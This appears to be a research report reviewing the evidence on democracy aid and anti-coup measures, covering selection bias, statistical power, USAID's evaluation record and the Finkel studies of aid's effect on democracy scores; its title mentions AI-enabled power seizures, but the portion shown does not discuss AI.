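# How well democracy assistance and anti-coup interventions work, and what that implies for preventing AI-enabled seizures of power

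## What counts as democracy assistance or an anti-coup intervention?

Democracy assistance is aid whose stated purpose is to build or protect democratic institutions, such as elections, courts, parties, media and civic groups. An anti-coup intervention is any action by outsiders to deter soldiers or other state elites from seizing power by force, or to make them hand it back. Both became routine after the Cold War. Rich Western governments paid for most of the aid, while regional organisations, notably the African Union, adopted anti-coup rules, which are treaty provisions or standing policies that commit states to punish or refuse to recognise a government that took power by force.

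In *What Future for International Democracy Support?* (2025), Carothers, Kleinfeld and Youngs, researchers at the Carnegie Endowment for International Peace, write that after tens of billions of dollars and euros of aid, autocracies have been hardening and democracies weakening for two decades. They conclude that the effort was inadequate, though not pointless. The trend alone can't establish even that, because we don't know how those two decades would have gone without the aid.

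### The tools

In an aid project, a donor gives a grant to a contractor or a non-governmental organisation (NGO) to do work such as training judges or helping an electoral commission run a vote. The main American agency for this work was the United States Agency for International Development (USAID), until the Trump administration dismantled it in 2025. *Sponsoring Democracy* (Scott and Steele, 2011) lists its aims as the rule of law and human rights, competitive elections, civil society (the associations that citizens form outside the state) and accountable government. Donors expect the money to build skill and organisation, so that courts and citizens can resist a government that cheats and leave it less room to do so. This can fail at any step, for example if a president sacks a well-trained judge.

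Donors can work with the state or with groups outside it. USAID did both in Cambodia in the late 1990s. It supported election monitoring and trained judges and lawyers, then suspended its aid to political and legal institutions after renewed violence in 1997 and turned to human-rights groups, women's associations and private legal aid. Carothers and colleagues describe a similar turn towards civic groups across the field over the past fifteen years, because fewer governments now show interest in top-down reform that donors could support.

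Election observation is a form of democracy assistance that provides scrutiny rather than money. The European Union (EU), the Organization of American States (OAS), the African Union and various NGOs send teams, normally at the host government's invitation, to observe the campaign, vote and count and publish their findings. Governments should commit less fraud if they expect observers to expose it, and losing parties have weaker grounds to reject a result after a favourable report. The EU sent eight full missions in 2025, including missions to Bolivia, Malawi and the Philippines (Youngs, Viudes Egea and colleagues, 2026, *European Democracy Support Annual Review 2025*).

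Political conditionality means making aid, trade or membership depend on a government's political conduct. It requires a donor or club with something to offer, such as the EU, which can offer membership. In the summer of 2025, Ukraine's president, Volodymyr Zelensky, signed a bill that weakened the independence of the country's anti-corruption agencies. Ukrainians protested, the EU suspended nearly €1.5 billion in aid, and Zelensky eventually dropped the measure, though it is hard to separate the effect of the protests from that of the suspension. In Georgia, the EU halted over €150 million and suspended parts of a visa agreement for officials, but the government became more authoritarian anyway. A government gives way only if it values what it stands to lose and believes that the donor will really withhold it. The EU's record gives governments reason to doubt that it will. Youngs and colleagues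 judge that in 2025 the EU chose not to act against autocratisation, a move away from democracy, far more often than it acted.

After a coup, foreign governments can cut off aid, freeze assets, ban the new rulers from travelling or decline to recognise them. They hope to pressure the officers into calling elections and to deter soldiers elsewhere from staging coups. Youngs and Carothers (2026) report in *Post-U.S. International Democracy Support*, for instance, that Japan suggested to Thailand's military rulers that it would cut aid and investment if they did not hold elections. Outsiders can also act before a coup succeeds. Carothers and colleagues cite the United States, which used its military partnership with Brazil to press the country's armed forces not to back Jair Bolsonaro's attempted coup around the 2022 elections. Researchers have difficulty measuring this kind of deterrence because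 it leaves very little evidence when it works.

Suspension bars a member state from an organisation's meetings and decisions until it meets stated terms. It does little direct financial damage, so any harm to the new rulers should come from neighbours refusing to treat them as the state's rightful representatives. They may then lose allies abroad and supporters at home. The African Union has suspended Burkina Faso, Gabon, Guinea, Mali, Niger and Sudan after recent coups. The legal category it uses, "unconstitutional change of government", also covers leaders who refuse to leave after losing an election or who change the constitution to block a change of power. Governments can evade such pressure. The coup leaders of Mali, Niger and Burkina Faso cited the anti-coup stance of the West African bloc ECOWAS (the Economic Community of West African States) as a reason for forming their own Alliance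 of Sahel States.

### Three different outcomes

People who praise or dismiss these tools often have different outcomes in mind. One is democracy where there was none before, usually achieved when the old regime is already relaxing its control. Donors pursued this goal in the 1990s, and many of their methods date from then.

Stopping democratic backsliding is different from stopping a coup. Backsliding is a substantial decline in a country's level of democracy, usually led by an elected government. The leader responsible holds office lawfully, may break no law at any step, and is the person foreign donors have to deal with. There is often no single day when an outsider could say the leader had crossed the line.

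A coup, by contrast, happens on a particular date and has identifiable perpetrators. In this report, the word means an illegal and overt attempt by soldiers or other state elites to remove the sitting head of government. Outsiders may try to prevent a coup or reverse it. A commentary in *Democracy Report 2026* (Nord, Altman and colleagues, 2026), written by four leading members of V-Dem, a research project that scores countries on democracy, rightly separates coups from backsliding. Falling scores for freedom of expression and association mostly reflect leaders who attack those freedoms from within the political system, while a more recent fall in the extent to which elected officials rule at all largely reflects coups in countries such as Mali, Niger and Myanmar. The four scholars think this more recent decline deserves more attention than it gets.

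A tool can succeed on one of these counts and fail on another. If coup leaders respond to pressure by holding an election but rig it, they have met the demand without making the country more democratic. Anti-coup rules also protect whoever holds office. The African Union suspended Gabon in 2023 after soldiers removed a president whose family had ruled for more than half a century.

Some events fit none of the categories well. South Korea's president, Yoon Suk Yeol, imposed martial law in late 2024 and lost power as a result. This was not a coup in the sense above, because he already held the office, and it was far too sudden to be ordinary backsliding.

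### How researchers put a number on democracy

To test whether any of this works across many countries, researchers need a score for how democratic each country is, and studies of democracy aid mostly use three. Freedom House, an American NGO, has its analysts and outside advisers answer 25 questions about each country, worth up to four points each, for a total out of 100, so one point is one step on one question. Older studies often use its ratings from 1 to 7, where 1 is the freest, so a fall means improvement. Polity, which academics compile, runs from −10 (full autocracy) to +10 (full democracy), so one point is a twentieth of the range.

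V-Dem relies on a larger panel. It asks experts on each country to rate hundreds of specific features, such as government censorship of the media, typically with five or more experts per feature so that no single opinion dominates. Its Electoral Democracy Index combines many of these ratings. A country scores high when its elections are free, fair and recurring, the people it elects hold the real power, all adults can vote, and parties, media and civic groups can operate freely enough for a reasonably level contest. The original scale runs from 0 to 1, but this report gives all scores on a scale from 0 to 100.

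For example, the United States' score fell from 84 in 2024 to 74 in 2025, the largest drop of any country that year, followed by Georgia's drop of 8. Most of the American fall came from lower ratings for expression and the media, while the experts' ratings for suffrage, association and the conduct of elections changed little or not at all. The experts rate elections only in years that have one, so the 2025 score still uses their ratings of the 2024 election. V-Dem's uncertainty range for the 2025 US score is 69 to 79, which has about a two-in-three chance of containing the true value.

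A five-point change for that country would therefore only move the best estimate to the edge of its uncertainty margin, and a one-point change would fall well within it. Nord and colleagues treat changes of less than five points as noise, and their standard method counts an episode of decline or improvement only if the change reaches ten points. The largest one-year fall since 1789 was 49 points, in the Netherlands in 1940, the year of the German invasion. That figure is from V-Dem's Liberal Democracy Index, which adds courts, legislatures and civil liberties to the electoral measure.

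Small effects can still be meaningful. Errors in individual scores partly cancel out across a hundred countries, so a study may detect an average gain of a point or less that nobody could see in any one country. But such a gain is well short of a change of regime. The choice of index matters too. The Congressional Research Service (2025), the research staff of the US Congress, cautions that a country's score may vary from one index to another.

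### Who pays, and how much

*Trends in Democracy Assistance* (Seligson, Azpuru and colleagues, 2008) traces the growth of US democracy aid from an effort focused mainly on Latin America in the late 1980s to a worldwide one by 2005, with new branches such as decentralisation and anti-corruption work. USAID's spending on it rose from $121 million in 1990 to $722 million in 2003, in inflation-adjusted 1995 dollars. Scott and Steele, who take these figures from a 2006 study by Finkel and colleagues, add that the 2003 sum was only about 9% of all USAID assistance.

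Later totals come from broader counts and differ slightly. According to the Congressional Research Service's *Democracy Promotion* (2017), the US government had allocated more than $2 billion a year over the previous decade. The State Department, USAID and the National Endowment for Democracy, a grant-making foundation that Congress funds, were among the bodies that managed the money. Carothers (2014) put the figure below $2 billion, after a 28% fall under President Obama. The two may differ because one counts money allocated and the other money spent, but they are of the same order of magnitude. According to an opinion article from the news outlet NOTUS, *How Pro-Democracy Foreign Policy Can Survive Trump and Emerge Stronger Than Ever*, USAID alone was spending nearly $2 billion a year on democracy grants shortly before it closed.

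European totals depend even more on definitions. The European Democracy Hub, which tracks this spending, counts twelve core areas, including electoral assistance, media support and anti-corruption work. In 2025 the EU allocated about €84 million from its dedicated programme for human rights and democracy abroad and a further €145.7 million to civil society groups outside its borders. It also says it is on track to devote 20% of its country and regional programmes to democratic governance and human rights, a much looser category, so comparisons between donors depend on which of these figures is used.

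The ranking of donors changed in 2025. Carothers and colleagues estimate that the Trump administration eliminated more than 80% of American democracy aid. Total American aid fell by 56.9% that year (OECD 2026), so democracy aid was apparently cut more deeply than other aid. Youngs and Carothers reported in June 2026 that the National Endowment for Democracy was still operating, with support from both parties in Congress, and that the State Department had some money left.

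Other donors have not replaced the lost funding. The European Commission, the EU's executive, is the largest source of European democracy aid, but its proposed budget for 2028–2034 drops the protected sum for democracy and human rights that the EU had kept for over thirty years. France, Germany, the Netherlands and Sweden have all cut their democracy aid since early 2025, and the United Kingdom has cut democracy aid more deeply than its other aid. Switzerland, Japan, South Korea and Taiwan have modestly raised their commitments, at least on paper. The United Nations Development Programme still funds governance projects on a large scale, and private foundations such as Ford and Open Society remain donors. African and Latin American democracies sign declarations but have little money to back them. The Organization of American States gave its Secretariat for Strengthening Democracy $5.2 million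 of its $92 million budget in 2025.

### Counterfactual, selection bias and null result

The rest of this report uses three terms from the study of evidence, and a maths tutor can illustrate all of them. Suppose a girl's mark rises from 60 to 70 after her parents hire a tutor. The counterfactual is the mark she would have got without the tutor. If she would have reached 68 anyway from school lessons, the tutor added two points, not ten. Researchers can't observe the counterfactual directly, so they estimate it, usually from people who didn't receive the intervention.

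Selection bias arises when those who receive help already differ from those who do not. Parents who hire tutors may be richer or more ambitious than others, which makes tutoring look more effective than it is, or they may have children who are falling behind, which makes it look less effective.

USAID used to point out that 36 of the 57 countries that democratised between 1980 and 1995 had received its assistance. We can't tell from this figure how many of the 36 would have democratised anyway, or how many other countries received assistance and stayed autocratic. Scott and Steele add that donors look for countries that seem ready for change, which could make assistance look more effective than it is.

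A null result is a finding in which the effect can't be distinguished from zero. If a school tries tutoring on ten pupils and sees no clear difference, the tutoring may be useless, or ten pupils may be too few to show a real benefit. The margin of error helps tell these apart, because only a narrow one around zero rules out a large effect.

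## Why is the effect of democracy assistance hard to measure?

Estimates of democracy aid's effect can be wrong because of bias, which consistently makes aid look better or worse than it is, or noise, which is random variation that hides a real effect. More data reduces noise but not bias.

### Donors choose where to spend

Donors do not choose the recipients of democracy aid at random. Scott, Rowling and Jones, who modelled how regime changes and media attention affect American democracy aid, note that earlier studies attributed donors' choice of countries partly to strategic interests and partly to democratic openings, when a regime starts to relax its control. Funding countries during an opening makes sense, since a government that wants a new electoral law is a better partner than one that doesn't, but it creates selection bias.

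Suppose, using invented numbers, that 40 of 100 countries are opening. Without aid, each opening country gains 5 points on the 100-point democracy scale over five years, and the other 60 gain nothing. Aid adds 1 point in every country that receives it. Donors favour openings, so they fund 30 of the 40 opening countries and only 10 of the other 60.

| Invented example | Aided countries | Their average change | Unaided countries | Their average change |
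|---|---|---|---|---|
| Opening | 30 | +6 | 10 | +5 |
| Not opening | 10 | +1 | 50 | 0 |
| All | 40 | +4.75 | 60 | +0.83 |

A researcher who compares the two averages in the bottom row gets an effect of 3.9 points, almost four times the true one. Comparing opening countries only with each other, and the rest only with each other, gives the true effect of 1 point in both groups. But researchers rarely know for certain which countries were opening. They use substitutes such as income, region and past scores, which don't capture private information, such as an embassy may have heard that the president has agreed to hold elections. Anything donors knew that researchers don't know still biases the estimate.

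Now suppose donors respond to crises instead. The 40 countries are sliding and would each lose 5 points without help, and everything else is as before. The aided countries now lose 2.75 points on average and the unaided ones 0.83, so aid appears to have lowered scores by 1.9 points even though it helped every country it reached. Donors also leave when things get worse, as USAID partly did in Cambodia after the violence of 1997. This makes aid look better, because the bad years then count as years without aid. Since donors do all of these things, we can't say in advance whether the overall error makes aid look better or worse than it is.

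### Small budgets and slow effects

*Countering autocratization from the outside* (Corda and Cassani, 2026) adds up the democracy aid that all donors reported to the OECD between 2002 and 2023. Africa received the most of any region, about $25.8 billion in 2022 dollars, or roughly $22 million per country per year if spread evenly over 54 countries and 22 years. The same countries went through wars, recessions, commodity booms and the deaths of long-serving leaders, any of which can change a political system much more than that amount of aid.

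A small aid budget probably has a small effect, and even a little bias can badly distort the estimate of a small effect. In the invented example, donors' preference for openings added 2.9 points to the estimate. If a careful researcher removed nine-tenths of that bias, 0.29 points would remain. That would hardly matter if aid raised scores by 5 points, but if aid raised them by 0.3, the estimate would still be about double the true effect.

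The effect is also hard to measure because aid can take years to work. If a donor helps to reform a law faculty in 2005, its graduates might first rule against a president in 2020. A researcher who compares each year's aid with the next year's democracy score will see no benefit in 2006, and will attribute the gain in 2020 to whatever donors were funding in 2019. Allowing for a longer delay gives unrelated events more time to affect the score. Researchers also have several delays to choose from, and may unintentionally choose the one that produces the clearest result.

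*Democracy Aid* (Kelemen and Knutsen 2026), a policy brief that argues for more such aid, cites one study in which long-term governance aid improved political institutions and another in which governments became more repressive after a sudden cut in aid to civil society. If both are right, a year without aid is a poor baseline, because the country may still be benefiting from old projects or suffering from the cut.

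### How many observations would a study need?

Democracy scores also move for reasons that have nothing to do with aid, including disagreements among the experts who do the rating. Researchers can work out roughly how much data they need to see an effect through this noise. For each of two groups, aided and unaided, they need about

n = 16(σ/δ)²

observations. Here σ is the standard deviation of the yearly changes, a measure of how widely they scatter for reasons other than aid, and δ is the true effect. The rule gives a study 80% power, which means an 80% chance of detecting an effect that really exists.

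The 16 comes from the usual test for whether an effect is real. Researchers usually require the estimate to be at least 1.96 standard errors from zero, which happens one time in twenty when a programme does nothing. (The standard error is the typical size of the chance error in an estimate.) For the estimate to pass this test 80% of the time, the true effect has to be about 2.8 standard errors, which is 1.96 plus 0.84. The standard error of the difference between two group averages is σ√(2/n). Setting δ equal to 2.8 times this and solving for n gives 15.7(σ/δ)², and 15.7 rounds to 16.

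In an invented but plausible example, the yearly noise σ is 3 points and the true effect δ is 0.3 points. Then (σ/δ)² is 100, and each group needs 1,600 country-years (one country observed for one year). If donors aided 50 countries and did not aid 50 others, researchers would have to follow all 100 for 32 years, nearly the whole period since the Cold War. An effect half as large would require four times as much data. Even these figures are too low, because the rule assumes independent observations, and a country that had a bad 2010 for unrecorded reasons will often have a bad 2011 too.

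A researcher with only 400 country-years per group would have about a 29% chance of detecting the same effect, so a null result would be very little evidence about whether aid works. A positive estimate would have to reach about 0.42 points to be statistically significant, so any that did would overstate the true effect of 0.3 points by at least 39%.

A larger sample would not remove selection bias. If donors favour countries that are opening up politically, a researcher with 3,200 country-years would still get the inflated figure, with a narrow margin of error.

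### What USAID's records contained

Evaluators can avoid some of these difficulties by studying projects instead of countries. USAID paid the National Research Council, the part of the US National Academies that carries out studies for the government, to advise on how best to do this. The result was *Improving Democracy Assistance* (National Academies, 2008). Its committee of six included scholars of democratisation and a former USAID mission director. Its teams visited USAID's offices in Albania, Peru and Uganda to see how staff evaluated projects.

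In the closing chapter, *An Evaluation Initiative to Support Learning*, the committee writes that decades of reports had produced plenty of data on outputs, such as judges trained and NGOs funded, but little credible evidence of impact. A project could meet all its targets and still fail, because the number of trained judges goes up with the budget even if no court rules differently. The committee could not fill this gap afterwards because USAID's files lacked measurements from before the projects began, measurements of outcomes, and data on comparable places without a project. Without data on comparable places, nobody could estimate what would have happened without the project.

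The committee did accept cross-country statistical evidence that American democracy aid had helped on average. Mitchell Seligson, a committee member, co-wrote the main study it relied on, which the next section examines. But USAID could not use an average across countries to decide whether to spend its next grant on judges or on village councils.

The committee put much of the blame on changes at USAID. Over four decades, the agency had shifted from employing its own development experts to managing contractors, who largely designed, ran and evaluated the projects. Its democracy officers rarely had training in impact evaluation, which estimates a project's effect by comparing what happened with what would have happened without it. Many contractors had the necessary skills or could easily have hired people who did, but USAID did not ask for such evaluations in its calls for proposals.

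Contractors who evaluate their own work also have a reason to hide failure. The committee noted that armies and hospitals had learned that punishing failure leads people to hide it, which prolongs the problem. Hidden failures make the published record too favourable. For example, if researchers evaluate a worthless project in 40 places, chance alone will make it look significantly beneficial in about one of them, and a reader who sees only that evaluation will conclude that the project works. It is hard to know how common this is in democracy assistance, because unreleased evaluations are hard to count.

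### What the committee recommended, and what USAID did

The committee proposed a five-year initiative under a senior USAID official, with its own budget so that country offices would not have to pay for it. USAID would choose three or four types of project that it ran in many countries, plus two or three assumptions behind its work, such as the idea that public services improve when citizens can oversee the spending. It would test these with random assignment wherever possible. For most other projects, USAID would take measurements before and after, with a comparison group where it could find one. The committee also wanted USAID to hire more social scientists with statistical training and to keep evaluators independent of the people running a project.

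The committee also said that officials should reward offices with good records when they find sound evidence that a project failed, and that Congress should not use such findings against foreign aid in general. In the committee's view, learning that half or two-thirds of the programmes worked would be a success.

USAID followed a good part of this advice. According to USAID (2022), it set up a team, including several academics, to learn about its democracy work, and it piloted more rigorous methods. Its *Evaluation Policy* (2011) committed the whole agency to higher evaluation standards. Staff from country offices designed impact evaluations at workshops, and USAID expected to complete them over the following three to five years. *Lessons Learned from 27 DRG Impact Evaluations* (Findley, Starosta and Sabet; DRG stands for democracy, human rights and governance) traces this work from the pilot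 through a series of programmes that began in 2010.

Twenty-seven impact evaluations is far more than USAID had before, but few relative to its spending on democracy. Impact evaluations were scarce in the agency's other work too. The Center for Global Development, a Washington think tank, cites a 2013 study which found that only 3% of all USAID evaluations between 2009 and 2012 were impact evaluations.

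USAID's staff also made little use of the results. When USAID reviewed its democracy evaluations, it found that some had made a difference, including one in Haiti that led to reforms of pre-trial detention. But in general, the evaluations came too late for the decisions they were meant to inform, the reports were hard to read and reached few people, and nobody had planned how to use the findings.

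### Does randomization suit only small local projects?

In a randomized field experiment, chance decides who receives the intervention, so the two groups differ only by luck and selection is largely no longer a problem. Sceptics in the aid world object that this works only for small local projects. A donor can draw lots among 500 villages, but a country has one constitution, one electoral commission and one supreme court. If donors favour projects they can randomize, they may learn a lot about village meetings and very little about the institutions that decide whether a president leaves office. A project that works in a few closely supervised villages may also fail when a government runs it nationwide. Larry Garber, a member of the committee, often questioned how frequently impact evaluations would be feasible.

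The committee replied that, based on what its teams had seen, USAID could probably evaluate real projects, not just simplified versions of them, and could randomize some. Much of USAID's work already took place at many sites, since it supported local councils, civic groups and lower courts. Scale has since become less of an obstacle. The Center for Global Development's *Two Decades of Progress* describes evaluations that are increasingly large enough to inform national policy and to test a programme under real conditions. Large samples are also easier to find within a country. A single national election might have enough polling stations to provide 1,600 observations per group, while the same number of country-years takes decades to accumulate.

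This answers the complaint about size better than the complaint about institutions. Randomly choosing which courts get training can show whether training changes how judges rule, but not whether the president then sacks those judges. Adding up local gains won't give the national effect either, if governments respond to pressure in one place by cheating in another. The committee seems to have understood these limits, since it recommended other designs where randomization was impossible, and long-term case studies of how countries had become democratic and what part aid had played.

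### What researchers have studied least

All these difficulties grow when the aim is to stop a democracy from declining. *International democracy promotion across two waves* (Leininger, 2026) reviews the relevance and effects of democracy promotion between 1995 and 2024, and what its scholars have overlooked. It separates democracy support, which helps countries become more democratic, from democracy protection, which counters a move towards autocracy, and asks whether a field that developed by studying support can deal with protection.

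Leininger (2022), in *International Democracy Promotion in Times of Autocratisation*, argues that specialists in democracy promotion tend to take up a subject only after other political scientists have described it. Scholars identified the present trend towards autocracy in the late 2010s, so research on how outsiders might resist it started late. She also finds the theory one-sided, because researchers mostly asked how outside help raises a country's level of democracy. Their evidence may not apply to preventing declines, since the causes of democratic gains differ considerably from the causes of declines.

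Her third complaint is that statistical studies usually treat democracy promotion as the same thing as democracy aid, because aid is what the OECD records. But a donor that funds civic groups may also be threatening sanctions or offering a trade deal. A researcher who counts only the money will attribute the combined effect to the aid, or blame the aid when a clumsy threat backfires.

The benefit of protecting a democracy is also harder to see in the data. If a country would have lost 10 points on a democracy index and outside help limits the loss to 6, the help did a lot of good, but the data still show a country that received aid and declined.

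Evidence from countries where democracy is backsliding is thin. In *The effects of democracy and freedom interventions in democratic backsliding contexts*, Lwamba, Marion and colleagues (2023) started with 1,867 studies of governance and democracy projects and found 197, from 35 countries, in which the project ran during an episode of backsliding. The projects were not necessarily designed to stop it, and few of the studies covered the media or corruption. They found no systematic review devoted to such settings. Germany's evaluation institute for development cooperation (DEval) began its own review with Leininger's institute because existing findings were inconsistent and, according to DEval's *Promoting and protecting democracy through development cooperation*, "far less is known" about protecting democracies than about building them.

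## Did countries that received more USAID democracy aid become more democratic?

On average they did, but the gains were small and researchers disagree about whether the aid caused them. The most influential estimate, which the National Research Council's committee relied on, comes from *The Effects of U.S. Foreign Assistance on Democracy Building, 1990–2003*, by Finkel, Pérez-Liñán and Seligson (2007). Most earlier statistical work had tested foreign aid as a whole, combining spending on courts with spending on vaccines. This study used 38,822 USAID budget records to isolate democracy aid. It covered 165 countries, which were all the independent states except thirty rich democracies.

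### The growth model

They used two measures of democracy, the Polity score and a scale that combined Freedom House's ratings for political rights and civil liberties, reversed so that 1 was the least free and 13 the most. They calculated each year's aid as the average of that year's budget and the previous year's, because USAID often spends money a year after Congress grants it.

Their model gives each country its own path over time:

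Dᵢₜ = aᵢ + bᵢt + cAᵢₜ + controls + eᵢₜ

Here D is the democracy score of country i in year t, and A is the aid it received, in millions of dollars. The starting level a and the yearly trend b differ by country, while c, the effect of aid, is the same for all of them. The last term, e, is the part of the score that the other terms don't explain.

Suppose, with invented numbers, that a country's democracy score starts at 5 and rises 0.1 a year, so the model predicts 5.3 in the third year. If the country receives an extra $10 million and scores 5.56, the model attributes the additional 0.26 points to the aid. Donors who favour steadily improving countries bias this estimate little, because the model already includes each country's trend. Sudden openings are a bigger problem. If a dictator dies and both the score and the aid budget jump, the model will attribute the jump in the score to the aid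 unless one of the controls accounts for it.

The controls include economic growth, political violence, the collapse of state authority, how democratic nearby countries are, the country's share of American military aid, and aid from other donors. The researchers also added features that barely change, such as population, income, inequality, ethnic diversity and years of democracy before 1990, to explain why countries start at different levels of democracy and change at different speeds.

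### What they found

An extra $10 million of democracy aid was associated with a gain of 0.26 points on the 13-point scale and just under half a point on the Polity scale. But the average country received only $2.3 million of democracy aid a year, which corresponds to about 0.06 points on the 13-point scale. American aid for other purposes had no detectable effect.

Finkel and colleagues point out that the average country was improving by only 0.04 points a year, so $10 million would produce about six times the usual annual change. This comparison overstates the aid's effect, because the trend adds another 0.04 every year, whereas in the basic model a steady $10 million a year keeps the score 0.26 points higher but doesn't add to that gain each year. The researchers did find some sign that the effect builds up, since the previous period's aid had its own effect. With that included, three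 years of extra aid at $10 million a year raised the score by a little over a third of a point.

They also split the aid by purpose and tested each part against a matching outcome. Election aid was associated with freer and fairer elections, and civil society aid with better conditions for civil society. But each extra $1 million of human rights aid was associated with a fall of 0.75 points on an index of freedom from killings, disappearances, torture and political imprisonment, on which the average country scores 50.

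The researchers offer three explanations. First, USAID may send human rights money to places where abuses are already getting worse, but they doubt this because the negative result held in a model designed to account for it. Second, stronger human rights groups may report more of the abuses that were happening anyway, so part of the measured fall would reflect better reporting. Third, governments under pressure may crack down harder on the opposition. The last two explanations have very different implications for a donor, and the data can't distinguish between them.

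### Did the aid follow democracy?

Donors may choose countries that are about to improve, and Finkel and colleagues tried to rule this out in several ways. They first gave every country and every year its own fixed adjustment, which removes any lasting difference between countries, measured or not. The estimated effect rose slightly, to 0.31 points per $10 million.

They then used instrumental variables, which change how much aid a country gets but can affect its democracy only through the aid. One was the number of times the *New York Times* mentioned a secretary or assistant secretary of state in connection with a country. More mentions predicted more aid in the next budget cycle. With this and other instruments, the effect was 0.21 points, and in a model that also included the previous year's democracy score it was 0.18.

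The newspaper instrument is open to doubt because a country that gets a lot of attention from the State Department probably also gets phone calls, visits and threats, which could change its politics without any aid. The instruments passed the standard statistical test, but that test compares instruments with one another, so it can miss a flaw they share.

Steele, Pemstein and Meserve (2020), in *Democracy Promotion and Electoral Quality*, tested whether the things donors pay for improve with aid. They kept the 2007 aid data and growth model but replaced the broad democracy scores with V-Dem's ratings of particular features of elections. Election aid had no reliable link with the accuracy of voter registers, or with the independence or competence of electoral commissions. Democracy aid as a whole had no reliable link with any of these, or with vote buying, voting irregularities or election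 violence. Of the eight features they tested, only government intimidation during elections improved. But the positive link reappeared when they went back to broad indices of democracy.

The 2007 finding on election aid fits this pattern, because its index of free and fair elections combined broad ratings such as Freedom House's score for political rights. So aid is linked to a country's overall democracy ratings but not to the specific institutions it was supposed to improve. One explanation is that governments intimidate voters less because they worry about how donors will react, which would help democracy without improving voter registers. Another is that countries receive the aid after they have already begun to improve.

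Steele and colleagues found some support for this second explanation. They found only 45 cases in which a large rise in aid came just before a large rise in democracy. Ten were in eastern Europe after the Soviet collapse, and others included South Africa at the end of apartheid and Sierra Leone at the end of its civil war. These countries received nearly 51% of all the democracy aid in the data. Few people would say that USAID ended apartheid, but a jump like South Africa's in 1994 can show up in the growth model as an effect of aid.

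They also built synthetic controls for comparison with countries whose scores had risen. These are weighted blends of other countries that had followed a similar path until then. Aid rose after democracy did, but they generally found no rise in democracy after aid rose. The estimates were noisy, and the result disappeared when they counted only very large rises in democracy, so they rightly hesitate to say that USAID chose countries that were already becoming more democratic. Their negative results are also limited because they didn't measure whether civic groups, which received a lot of the money, got stronger.

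### The 2018 update

USAID later paid for a new round of research. *Effects of U.S. Foreign Assistance on Democracy Building* (Finkel, Pérez-Liñán and colleagues, 2018) covered 145 countries from 2001 to 2014 and used V-Dem's Electoral Democracy Index. It compared each year's democracy score with average aid over the previous two years, so the 2010 score is matched with aid from 2008 and 2009. This makes it less likely that aid sent in response to a political opening in 2010 is mistaken for its cause.

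An extra $10 million was associated with a gain of about a third of a point out of 100, with a statistical margin of roughly 0.1 to 0.5 points. A typical recipient got around $7 million a year, which implies a gain of about a fifth of a point, far below the five-point changes that V-Dem's researchers treat as noise in a single country. When aid is measured per person or as a share of the economy instead of in plain dollars, the estimated effect is still positive but can't be statistically distinguished from zero.

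The new study deals less convincingly with selection than the old one. Its main instrument was American inflation, which changes the real value of a budget but is the same for every recipient in a given year, so it can't explain why one country got more than another. The team added instruments built mathematically from the other variables. The corrected estimates, 0.17 to 0.26 points per $10 million, were close to the uncorrected ones. But none of the models passed the test of whether the instruments were unrelated to the unmeasured causes of democracy, and the team concedes that some selection bias may remain.

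The pattern by type of aid didn't hold up well either. In the 2007 study, aid for elections, civil society and media each seemed to improve the area it targeted. In the later data, only aid for good governance, such as local government and anti-corruption work, had a positive effect on the area it targeted. Aid for courts, human rights, civic groups and media had no detectable effect. The 2018 team doesn't think these results are strong evidence that one type works better than another.

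### Was aid really twenty times more effective in the 1990s?

In their summary, Finkel and colleagues put the effect in 1992–2000 at about 7 points per $10 million, more than twenty times the later figure. If that were right, the average recipient in those years would have gained 1.6 points, which is believable. But Egypt consistently received $30 million to $50 million a year, so its score would have been 21 to 35 points higher than without aid. Its actual Freedom House rating stayed around 3 out of 13. Haiti in the mid-1990s received $25 million to $30 million more than the average country, which would have raised its score by about 20 points.

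The other estimates for the period are much lower. The table expresses each gain as a percentage of its scale so the estimates can be compared. The comparison is only rough, because the dollars are from different base years and the scales measure somewhat different things.

| Source and period | Measure | Gain per $10 million | As % of the scale |
|---|---|---|---|
| Finkel and colleagues, 1990–2003 | Freedom House, 1 to 13 | 0.26 | 2.2 |
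| Finkel and colleagues, 1990–2003 | Polity, −10 to +10 | 0.47 | 2.4 |
| Steele and colleagues, 1990–2003 | Electoral Democracy Index | 1.7 | 1.7 |
| Finkel and colleagues, regression results, 1992–2001 | Electoral Democracy Index | 1.0 to 1.1 | 1.0 to 1.1 |
| Finkel and colleagues, summary, 1992–2000 | Electoral Democracy Index | 7 | 7 |

The last two rows come from the same report, and the figure of 7 looks like a mistake in the summary. The regression results give about 1 point per $10 million, with an upper bound just below 2. Any drop after 2001 was therefore from about 1 point to between a third and a half of a point. The decline was only weakly significant in one of the two models of electoral democracy and statistically indistinguishable from chance in the other.

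The spending data also changed. The team used planned budgets for the 1990s, an average of planned budgets and committed money for 2001–2007, and committed money alone for the years after 2007. They warn that they can't tell whether aid became less effective or the two data sources are incompatible.

### Conditions under which aid did less

Diminishing returns may also explain some of the decline. In the 2018 study, $10 million was associated with a gain of about half a point in a country with no recent democracy aid. The gain was about a third of a point where earlier spending had averaged $100 million a year, and about a quarter of a point where it had averaged $200 million. The effect became undetectable somewhere between $200 million and $300 million a year. Only a few countries received that much, chiefly Iraq and Afghanistan, and their large budgets came after 2001.

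These countries can distort an average that treats every dollar alike. Another version of the analysis uses the logarithm of aid, so each further dollar counts for less. Its coefficients imply that the first $10 million raises a country's score by about 1.4 to 1.7 points, while an increase from $100 million to $110 million raises it by less than a tenth of a point. If that is right, the first $10 million did about as much good after 2001 as the estimates for the 1990s suggest. This is speculative, since wars in Iraq and Afghanistan could have kept scores low whatever USAID spent. Still, the logarithmic version suggests that donors would get more by spreading money across many countries than by concentrating it in a few.

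The evidence on backsliding is less clear than the summary of the 2018 study implies. The team identified 45 episodes in which a country was becoming more autocratic. Aid's link with electoral democracy was about the same during those episodes as at other times. Its link with liberal democracy fell below zero, but the margin of error included zero, and the fall was statistically significant in only one of the two models. A separate test, based on how much a country's score had changed over the previous four years, found no difference. These results don't show that aid to backsliding countries is useless, because with so few episodes the study could easily have missed either a benefit or a harm.

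Democracy aid was slightly less effective where the United States also gave a lot of military assistance. Its effect was about a tenth smaller at $1 billion a year of military assistance and became undetectable only at around $4 billion, a level that only Poland, Iraq and Afghanistan exceeded. The weapons may not be what weakened the aid in these extreme cases, because countries that receive billions in weapons tend to be at war or strategically vital.

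The team tested about a dozen such conditions, including the age of the population, ethnic diversity and who had colonised the country. They found a stronger effect in former French colonies than in former British ones. With so many comparisons, this may be chance, and there is no obvious reason why French rule should make American grants work better.

### Other studies of aid and democracy

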